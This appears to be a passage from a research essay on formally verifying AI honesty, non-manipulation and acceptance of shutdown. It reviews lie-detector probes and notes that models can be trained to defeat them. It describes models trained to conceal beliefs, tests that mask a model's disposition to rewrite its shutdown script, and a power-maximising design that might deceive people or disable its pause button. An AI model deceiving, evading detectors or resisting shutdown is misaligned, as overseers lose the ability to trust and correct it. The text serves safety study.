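Truthfulness is the easiest of these properties to formalise because its definition does not refer to mental states. Software can enforce truthfulness wherever it can look up the facts, as when it copies account balances from a ledger. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a limit on systems that are truthful about everything, which is that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their definitions, a system is *safe* if it answers every question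 correctly or abstains, *trusted* if people assume that it is safe, and an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that always finishes and that people ask whether programs stop. Like the programs that Pérez-Acle wrote to defeat checkers, program G consults A about itself and makes the answer "G stops" false:

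```
program G:
    if A answers "G stops":
        run forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

A safe system therefore never gives that answer, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument, which gives humans a proof that G stops even though A can never output that conclusion.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to searching large networks of connected points. They also relax the definition of safety so that A may answer with a probability within 0.25 of the true one. Under this definition, A always abstains on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99 percent.

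The theorem depends heavily on its definitions. Under them, a system that fails to solve a single problem is not an AGI, and the proof builds that problem around the system's own answer. A person would fail the same test. If G ran forever whenever a mathematician certified that it stops, and stopped otherwise, she could never correctly certify it, though any colleague who trusted her could prove that it stops. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior, and they say that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of problems. The human proof also assumes that A is safe, so if people trust A only because it passed some tests, the proof is no more certain than those tests.

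The theorem's definition of "safe" also differs from what claim C requires. Under that definition, a system is safe if it abstains from every question or misleads people with true statements, as Bronston did, but not if it makes an honest mistake. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that non-deception is impossible.

### Belief as a stipulation

Defining honesty requires defining belief. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, represents belief with an operator B, where B<sub>*s*</sub>*p* means that speaker *s* believes *p*. A typical model lists the possible situations and specifies which of them each agent considers possible. An agent believes whatever is true in every situation it considers possible.

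*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) surveys definitions of this kind. Some require the speaker to believe that *p* is false (B<sub>*s*</sub>¬*p*), and others require only that the speaker does not believe *p* is true (¬B<sub>*s*</sub>*p*). A seller who says a car has no faults without ever having inspected it meets only the second condition. A language model that makes up an answer is in much the same position, so engineers have to decide whether claim C should cover it.

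A computer can check these definitions in any finite model, but somebody has to write the agent's beliefs into the model first. This works well for a system that keeps its information in a database, because engineers can stipulate that the system "believes" exactly what the database contains and then prove that it reports nothing else. A trained network has no such list of beliefs for engineers to consult.

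### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Another way is to infer beliefs from what an agent would do if its situation were different. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions. Both papers use *structural causal games*, diagrams that show which chance events and decisions affect which others, and what each player gains.

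A seller offers a car that is faulty with probability 0.3. The seller knows its condition and tells the buyer either "sound" or "faulty", and the buyer then decides whether to buy. A sound car is worth 1,000 euros more to the buyer than its price, and a faulty one 2,000 euros less. The seller makes 1,000 euros from a sale and mildly dislikes lying, so telling the truth is worth another 100 euros to the seller.

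In one equilibrium, the seller always says "sound", and the buyer buys after hearing "sound" but would refuse after hearing "faulty". The buyer gains 100 euros on average (0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 2,000), so buying is worthwhile. Now suppose the car is faulty.

- *Belief.* An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false. The buyer buys, as someone who knew the car was sound would do, and would have refused after seeing the fault. The buyer therefore believes that the car is sound, which is false.
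- *Intention.* An agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other policy would suit it just as well. Always saying "sound" earns the seller 1,070 euros on average and honesty earns 800. If the buyer were certain to buy the faulty car anyway, honesty would earn 1,100. The seller therefore says "sound" in order to cause the purchase.
- *Deception.* A speaker deceives a hearer about a proposition if the speaker intentionally causes the hearer's decision, the hearer falsely believes the proposition, and the speaker does not believe it. The seller would say "sound" whatever the car's condition, so by the test above the seller does not believe that the car is sound. All the conditions hold.

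Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that applies these definitions to every possible setting of a small game, so it detects all deception and raises no false alarms. They used it during training to reject deceptive policies, and in both of their test games the agent learned the best honest policy. A cruder method, which removed the agent's influence on the other player, also prevented deception. But in one game the agent then learned nothing, because it could earn a reward only by informing the other player. Sahbane and colleagues warn that checking every setting may be impractical for larger problems.

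Whether a statement deceives also depends on the hearer. If 40 percent of such cars were faulty, a buyer who knew the seller's policy would expect to lose 200 euros and would refuse, so the same words would no longer deceive. A proof of non-deception must therefore include a model of the hearer in its assumptions about the environment.

The definition of belief also has odd consequences. The buyer in the example knows that the seller always says "sound" and still puts the chance of a fault at 30 percent. It seems more natural to call this buyer's purchase a gamble than to say the buyer believes the car is sound. The seller's policy does harm the buyer, who would gain 700 euros on average from an honest seller instead of 100, but the harm comes from withheld information, which the definition describes as a false belief. The definition also implies that the seller, who has inspected the car,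 has no belief about its condition, because the seller's only action is to say "sound" in either case. If the game also let the seller decide whether to drive the car home, that decision would reveal the seller's belief.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a full definition of intention. Let *U* be the agent's total gain, π its policy and π′ an alternative. The agent intends a set of outcomes if

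E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[*U*, with those outcomes fixed as they are under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes or settings would satisfy this. For the seller, the inequality is 1,070 ≤ 1,100. The minimality condition excludes side effects. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car, he did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have wanted the fire even if the car had been doomed anyway.

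Observers cannot usually calculate these averages for an AI system, so Ward and colleagues add a test that uses only behaviour: fix an outcome and check whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this test gives the same answers as the full definition if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains from the change. They argue that GPT-4 (2023) comes close enough for the test to be useful.

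The paper's own examples show how easily the test can go wrong. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call an ambulance and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. A reasonable inference is that the first answer was meant to get the user to call an ambulance. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Read literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the subject of the text. Adding a sentence to a prompt can change several things at once, unlike fixing a single variable in a causal game.

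### Belief as a pattern of activations

A third way is to look for beliefs inside the network. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. For example, they run thousands of true and false statements through a language model and train the probe to classify each statement as true or false from the activations. If the model then outputs a statement that the probe classifies as false, they treat it as a possible lie.

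A verifier could in principle prove that a network's assertions agree with a probe. Let *a*(*x*) be the network's activations on input *x*, and let *g* be a probe for statement *p* that returns a number from 0 to 1. The specification is that *g*(*a*(*x*)) ≥ 0.5 for every *x* in a stated range on which the network asserts *p*. Many probes are weighted sums of the activations, so a verifier can treat such a probe as an extra unit of the network.

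The small payments network shows what such a proof establishes. Its inputs are ratings from 0 to 10 for the payment's size (*x*<sub>1</sub>) and the supplier's familiarity (*x*<sub>2</sub>). Suppose researchers notice that the unit *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) is at least 7 for many fraudulent requests, and interpret this as the network "believing" that a request is fraudulent. They can prove that the network never approves a request when *h*<sub>2</sub> is at least 7. In that case, *x*<sub>2</sub> is at most 3, so *h*<sub>1</sub>, the sum of the two ratings, is at most 13. The score *h*<sub>1</sub> − 2*h*<sub>2</sub> is then at most 13 − 14 = −1, so the network rejects the request.

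This covers every possible request, but *h*<sub>2</sub> only measures how far the payment's rating exceeds the supplier's. The proof does not show that a high value amounts to a belief about fraud. Any proof about a probe has this limitation, so its strength as evidence of honesty depends on whether the probe detects belief.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two kinds of probe on LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta. The first kind, trained on labeled statements, correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of statements about scientific facts. On negations of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it did worse than guessing, with 37 to 41 percent correct. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negations only to between 53 and 60 percent.

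The second kind of probe needs no labels. It looks at a statement and its negation, gives them the values *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup>, and learns to minimise

(1 − *p*<sup>+</sup> − *p*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>2</sup>

The first term requires the two values to add up to 1, and the second requires one of them to be close to 0. A probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it satisfies both perfectly. In two of the three layers examined, the probes learned roughly this rule. Their accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent.

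Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better logic would not solve the problem. The probabilities that a statement is and is not "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1, so a probe for that property would pass the same test. They therefore add further conditions: the activations must carry information about truth, the system must use them for its task, and it must be possible for them to be wrong. To illustrate the second condition, they imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always mistaken. The predictions are based on the uncle's advice but are not his beliefs, because he invests according to his own forecasts.

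In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a related problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a system to report what it has worked out even when people cannot check the answer. Suppose accountants label thousands of invoices as genuine or forged, and researchers train a probe on an assistant's activations to match the labels. The probe might detect what the assistant has worked out about each invoice, or it might predict what an accountant would conclude. If the accountants label every training invoice correctly, either kind of probe can match all the labels. The two differ only on forgeries good enough to fool the accountants, which are the cases where people most need the probe.

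Language models may still have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that a system trained to predict text cannot have any, because tracking what is true may help it predict text. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, cites a network trained on the board game Othello that maintains an internal representation of the board. It also reports that larger models answer related questions consistently more often, which makes it more reasonable to attribute beliefs to them.

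### Examples of deception that researchers can trust

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they know are deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have enough of these examples. The paper is about *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only have learned a reflex, like an opossum that plays dead.

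Role-play creates another ambiguity. One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks about a security breach that nobody else is supposed to know about. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. The benchmark would count the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the scene to be real. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini maintained the claim so firmly under questioning that the researchers think it was sincere.

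More fundamentally, Smith and colleagues argue that behaviour reveals an agent's beliefs only to someone who knows what the agent wants. People can work out what a dog believes about a bowl of food because they know that dogs want to eat. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so many combinations of them fit the same behaviour. Smith and colleagues suggest that studying systems that take actions may help, because an action can contradict what the system says. But they add that apparent deception is often at least as hard to label outside constructed tests as within them. They do not conclude that detectors must fail.

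In practice, researchers often replace belief with something they can observe. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This definition is easy to apply, but it assumes that the instructions did not change the model's belief or lead it to role-play.

### Results from recent lie detectors

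*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the most thorough recent test. The researchers first prompted 31 models to lie about facts they knew, then trained 13 versions of two models to hide something. One of these versions treats its user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about the user's day into French, it uses feminine forms, but when asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender. Before it answers, its written reasoning states both that it knows and that it should deny knowing.

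This is much better evidence of belief than a false statement alone, because the model uses the information elsewhere. On new tasks of this kind, the versions based on the newer model behaved consistently with the hidden belief in 78 percent of cases.

Cooney and colleagues compared two probes and a classifier that analyses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers passed as honest. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives medians.

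| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All of these detectors worked better on prompted lies when the models were more capable. That is encouraging, but the fall on trained lies matters more for claim C, because the worrying case is a model that has learned to deceive without instructions. Another AI model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so this result partly reflects that selection.

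They acknowledge that this circularity is hard to avoid. To show that a model is lying, researchers have to establish what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Their test can therefore include only lies that some method can detect.

A probe's detection rate also depends on how its threshold is calibrated. An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in the code that set the threshold, and the corrected figure was 73.2 percent. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a lie. Out of a million answers, such a probe would catch 732 lies and miss 268, but it would also flag 9,990 honest answers. About 7 percent of the flagged answers would be lies. The probe could help an investigator decide which answers to examine, but it falls far short of guaranteeing honesty.

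Even a perfect lie detector would miss deception that doesn't involve lying. Berger wrote a lie, an honest answer and a misleading but not false answer to each of 97 questions. For example, a model asked which industry the chip company Broadcom operates in could mislead by replying that Broadcom originally made LEDs. When told to deceive without lying and given two worked examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times. Probes trained on isolated statements from three small models flagged 79 to 84 percent of the lies but only 47 to 57 percent of the misleading answers.

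Training the probes on short dialogues raised the second range to between 64 and 83 percent. This is a real improvement, although the probes may partly have detected answers that did not address the question. Berger suggests looking for a model's representations of its hearer's beliefs, which is closer to the definition of deception.

A model can also learn to evade a detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for reading out knowledge a model conceals, but reports that a model can be trained to defeat it. The paper recommends using the method alongside other checks. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade detection, so even their low scores may be optimistic.

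### What can be verified of claim C

Given any measure of belief *B*, we can specify honesty as the condition that *B*(*x*, *p*) holds whenever the system asserts *p* on input *x*. This specification is as precise as claim A. If *B* means "the ledger contains *p*", engineers can enforce the condition. If *B* is a probe, proving the condition is feasible for small networks, but nobody has shown that any probe measures belief well enough for such a proof to establish honesty.

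Claim C also requires the speaker's intention and the hearer's belief. Both have formal definitions, and a computer can check them exhaustively in a small game. For a language model talking to the public, there is no adequate model of the hearer and no clean way to change one fact at a time. Nobody can currently verify claim C for such a system, and more computing power alone would not change that.

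Well-designed tests may resolve some of this uncertainty, because they can expose a belief that a system uses in its actions, as in the French translation. If two accounts of a system's beliefs predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, there may be no fact about which is correct, but the difference would not affect what the system does.

In the meantime, a company can replace parts of claim C with conditions that do not mention belief. It could require the assistant to give a customer and an auditor the same factual answer. This condition compares two runs, so it is a 2-safety hyperproperty like claim B. It would expose an assistant that lies only to customers but miss one that tells everyone the same lie. Comparing the assistant's statements with its actions could reveal some of those lies. To prevent answers like Bronston's, the company could list facts the assistant must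 always disclose, such as every fee on an account. An assistant could meet all these conditions and still mislead people about something not on the list, or influence them without saying anything false.

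## Test whether manipulation and loss of autonomy can be specified

We can tell whether a statement is a lie by comparing it with what the speaker believes. This comparison doesn't reveal manipulation, because a manipulator may say only true things. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by mentioning recent crashes that really happened.

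A specification can't forbid all influence either, because people often want it. A program that chooses maths exercises has to change what students believe to be useful, and a student may have asked for that. The specification has to permit the maths program and forbid the talk about crashes, although both change someone's mind without a false statement.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

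Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of four elements.

| Element | Meaning | What someone has to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people increases the system's reward in training | How the training data, the objective and people's reactions affect one another | Separating a person's beliefs from their preferences, and both from the system |
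| Intent | The system does something like planning how the influence will serve an objective | The system's objective and its model of the world, or how its behaviour changes when influence no longer pays | Researchers do not agree on a test |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | What the person understands about the system | The question itself can prompt people to say yes, and even designers may not know what the system does |
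| Harm | The influence leaves the person worse off | What would have happened to the person otherwise | Deciding which changes in a person are bad |

These elements do not always occur together. A language model can pick up manipulative phrases from novels without any reward for using them. A system that tries random actions during training might mislead someone by accident, and few people would call that manipulation if it never happened again. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they do not. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire. For example, a countdown clock on a sales page may rush buyers into a purchase even if the page explains why the clock is there.

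Researchers often measure something simpler than what they define. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, and measures its effect by how far the user's beliefs shift. A good maths program would also shift beliefs a long way, so the measurement is evidence of manipulation only once someone has shown that a hidden objective exists.

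### Incentives in causal diagrams

Incentive has the clearest formal definition of the four elements. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it using *causal influence diagrams*, which have one node for the system's decision, one or more for its utility (the quantity it maximises), and the rest for other relevant variables. Arrows lead from causes to effects. In one example, a system chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect how often the user clicks.

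Suppose the system can show ten political or ten neutral posts. Political posts polarise the user, and neutral ones leave the user calm. The number of clicks is:

| | Calm user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 3 | 8 |
| Neutral posts | 5 | 5 |

The system gets 8 clicks from political posts and 5 from neutral ones, so it shows political posts. To find out whether it has an incentive to control the user's opinion, we keep the political posts but give the user the opinion that neutral posts would have produced. The clicks fall from 8 to 3. In general, there is an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision *a* gives

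E[*U* with *X* as it would be under *a*] ≠ E[*U*]

where *U* is the system's utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the utility. A computer can check this quickly even in a large diagram. If there is no such path, the incentive is impossible whatever the numbers are.

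The proof assumes the diagram is right. If an engineer forgets the arrow from posts to opinions, the check misses an incentive that the system has. Language models are especially hard to diagram this way, and in 2023 Carroll, Chan and colleagues knew of no work that had applied these diagrams to them.

A control incentive can exist without an intention. As Ward and colleagues explain, it requires only that an optimal policy would gain or lose from control over the variable. Suppose political posts got 7 clicks from a calm user and 6 from a polarised one. The system would still choose them over neutral posts, and it would have a control incentive because 7 and 6 differ. But polarising the user would now reduce clicks, so it would be a side effect rather than an aim.

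### Objectives that ignore effects on preferences

Engineers could try to penalise manipulation, but then they would have to write down which opinions a user ought to have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid this by removing the incentive. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A *path-specific objective* scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under a default action. If *Z* is the delicate part and *d* the default, the score of action *a* is

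*U*(*a*, *Z* as it would be under *d*)

In the posts example, let *Z* be the user's opinion and let the default be neutral posts. Both kinds of post are then scored for a calm user. Political posts score 3 and neutral posts score 5, so the system shows neutral posts.

Farquhar and colleagues test the idea on a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person to get the 10 points. The new objective scores the robot as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way.

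The result depends on the choice of default. If the company uses its existing feed as the default, and that feed already polarises users, the calculation is based on a polarised user, for whom political posts score 8, so the system shows them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines: simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate part normally develops, or freezing it at its present value. Each requires knowledge about people that the designers may not have. For effects over more than one step, designers cannot get this knowledge from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions.

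Removing the incentive does not remove the effect. If calm users clicked on 6 of the political posts, the system would show political posts for that reason alone, and users would still become polarised. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called *stability*, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to damage it. They describe proving stability as an open challenge. They also simulated a recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they see. The new objective slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

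### Preferences that change

Both of these approaches treat a change in preferences as something the system should not aim for. But an assistant that works with someone for years will affect what they want, and its designers have to decide whether the person's wishes from before or after the change count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalises this problem as a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a set Θ of "cognitive states" the person can be in, a reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub> for each cognitive state θ, and a rule for how the system's actions change both the world and the person.

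In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, and each showing is worth −100 to him. After the first one he becomes a believer, and each showing is worth +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original state. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the system shows him conspiracy theories ten times. The total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by the preferences he has at each showing, −1,000 by his original preferences, and +1,000 by his preferences as a believer.

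Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives, and all of them have defects.

| Whose preferences judge the system's actions? | Defect |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please, as with Bob |
| Those the person ends up with | Rewards such changes even more, since the original preferences never count |
| Those the person starts with | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
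| Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out improving on that course, and may still reward bad influence |
| Those at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
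| All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | May allow only doing nothing, as with Bob |

Using a person's starting preferences can also fail when those preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he is now unhappy at every step.

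The last objective in the table comes closest to a verifiable specification. Its main condition, *unambiguous desirability*, requires that for every θ in Θ, the system's policy has an expected total reward at least as high as a policy of doing nothing. For a small model with known rewards, a computer can calculate both totals. But "doing nothing" needs a definition. For a news feed, it could mean showing posts in order of date, showing them at random, or having no feed at all, and a policy may pass against one baseline and fail against another.

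Another limit is that the formal structure alone may not determine which objective is right, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out. Better data would not remove this limit. Suppose the system offers Bob hard exercise instead of conspiracy theories. He dislikes it at first and values it once he is fit, with the same rewards of −100 and +100. Many people would now approve of the influence, although the mathematics has not changed.

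### Autonomy as the number of options left

Some researchers try to avoid judging preferences by protecting people's ability to act on whatever preferences they have. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined an agent's *empowerment* as the greatest amount of information that its actions can carry about what happens next:

*E* = max *I*(*a*; *s*′)

Here *I* is the mutual information, in bits, between the action *a* and the resulting state *s*′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If each action can lead to only one state, *E* is log<sub>2</sub> of the number of different states the agent can reach.

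Suppose an employee is choosing among four pension plans with an assistant's help. The employee can reach four outcomes, so their empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant lets the deadlines for two of the plans pass, two outcomes remain and empowerment falls to 1 bit, which reflects a real loss.

Now suppose the assistant keeps all four plans available but spends months telling the employee true stories about people who did badly with three of them. The employee comes to want only the fourth, on which the assistant's maker earns a commission. Empowerment is still 2 bits, because it depends only on which plans the employee could choose, not on how the employee came to want one of them.

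Measuring the variety of actual choices would not solve this. If the employee was equally likely to choose any of the four plans before and is now certain to choose the fourth, the uncertainty about the choice has fallen from 2 bits to 0. It would have fallen just as far if an honest adviser had shown that the fourth plan was the cheapest.

Keeping options open is still a useful guarantee, and it is easy to formalise. For every run, every moment before the deadline and every plan the employee might choose, there must be a run that is the same up to that moment and ends in that plan. This is a rule that compares runs, in the AE form, and a computer can check it exhaustively in a finite model. Somebody has to decide which outcomes count as different, because otherwise the same plan under four names would count as 2 bits.

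Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, develop a measure that takes account of people's limited knowledge and reasoning. If *V*(*g*) is the probability that a person who pursues goal *g* will achieve it, their power is

*W* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ *V*(*g*)<sup>ζ</sup>

where the sum is over all possible goals and ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With four goals that the person can achieve for certain, *W* is 2 bits. If an unreliable clerk carries out each choice only half the time and ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and *W* is 0.

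By this measure, having too many options can reduce a person's power, because people make more mistakes when they choose from a long list. In a simple case, power is highest with about (e<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β describes how reliably the person picks the best one. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six.

Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI system should increase this power for everyone over the long term, but without maximizing the measure, in case it leaves out something important. The system scores each person as −2<sup>−*W*</sup>, so taking away someone's last choice between two options (from 1 bit to 0) lowers that person's score by 0.5. Giving more options to one person who already has at least 1 bit always adds less than 0.5, so it cannot make up for the loss.

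They tested the method in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without being told where the person wanted to go. The test shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but it did not cover manipulation because the simulated person had no opinions to manipulate.

The measure deliberately leaves out people's actual goals, so it has the same limitation as the pension example. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more goals. It might disable its own pause button if it considered itself very useful. They say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since the system would cause them only when doing so increased total power. That argument holds only if the measure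 captures what matters about power, which these cases give us reason to doubt.

### The EU ban as a specification

Legislators can't wait for researchers to agree on a definition of manipulation. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* reports that Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, and that the European Commission adopted guidelines on interpreting the Act's bans two days later. The non-binding guidelines divide each ban into conditions that must all be met, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. This makes Article 5(1)(a) easy to write as a formula, with "and" between the conditions.

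| Condition | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes, from ordinary records |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | In part. Software can detect an image that appears too briefly to notice, but "manipulative" needs a judge |
| The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour | An experiment can estimate the effect. The objective may show in documents or in the training set-up |
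| The distortion impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they would not otherwise have made | An experiment can show different decisions on average, but not for one person. "Informed" needs a judge |
| This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Sometimes for financial loss. Otherwise it needs a judge |

Several of these terms have open texture, so no list of techniques will settle every future case. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposed interpreting the word "purposefully" through incentives, intent and covertness, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. This fits the third condition, which an effect alone can satisfy. A specification that required intent would therefore be too narrow.

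A violation requires every condition to hold, so a company can show that it complies by ruling out just one, which is often much easier than defining manipulation. Suppose a pension assistant can only display the four plans in alphabetical order, with figures that software copies from an official register. A proof about that software would largely rule out the second condition, although a court would still decide whether the display was deceptive. A company could not make such a simple argument about an assistant that converses freely.

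### What persuasion experiments measure

The best available evidence on free conversation comes from experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

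AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. Elite competitive debaters shifted them by 8.3 points more, and by 9.7 after coaching. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and message length, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. In the fourth study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

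The effects on opinion faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect reliably. The difference in donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. These figures come from volunteers who usually talked to a stranger for 10 to 14 minutes, so they do not measure the effect of years of daily conversation with an assistant.

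The study gives a good estimate of the average change in opinion or behaviour, which a specification might limit. But this change is not the same as manipulation. The AI systems were instructed to persuade by giving information, and a participant who changed their mind after learning accurate facts counts the same as one who was misled. Asking users whether they feel manipulated is a weak test, because the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

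An average can also hide large effects on a few users. If an assistant shifts the opinion of one user in a hundred by 60 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the average shift is 0.6 points. A company could instead limit the share of users whose opinions move by more than 20 points, but some people's opinions move that far between two surveys even without the assistant. A comparison group shows how many such people there are but doesn't identify them.

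Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what influence they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. A company could require people's approval both times, and an auditor could check the answers. This would protect Bob, who would have refused the conspiracy theories in advance even though he approved of them later. It would also stop the assistant from talking him into exercise, unless he had agreed beforehand to let it try.

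## Test dispositions such as accepting correction and shutdown

Someone who agreed to an assistant's influence may later want to turn the assistant off. Claim D, that a system lets people shut it down, describes a *disposition*, which is what a system would do under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur.

### Why a passed test may not reveal a disposition

Philosophers showed in the 1990s that a disposition can't always be defined by how something would respond to a trigger. One such definition is that a system accepts shutdown if it would stop when someone gave the command. C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the "electro-fink", that makes the wire live whenever something conductive touches it. The wire passes the test for being live, although it is dead when nobody is testing it. A device that did the reverse would make a live wire seem dead.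 A *mask* leaves a disposition in place but stops it from showing, as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking when dropped.

A shutdown test can create the disposition it is meant to measure or hide one that is already there. Suppose testers begin each session with a page of instructions about complying with shutdown. If the model complies only because of that page, the test has created the disposition to comply, as a fink does. Suppose instead that the test computer doesn't let the model edit the shutdown script. A model that would rewrite the script if it could will still stop on command, because the missing permission masks its disposition to resist.

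In 1997, David Lewis proposed judging an object's dispositions by what it would do in a test if it kept the inner properties it had beforehand. Engineers can partly do this by copying a model's weights and holding them fixed. But instructions in the prompt can still change the model's behavior, and fixing the weights doesn't rule out masks, which are conditions that keep a disposition from showing without removing it.

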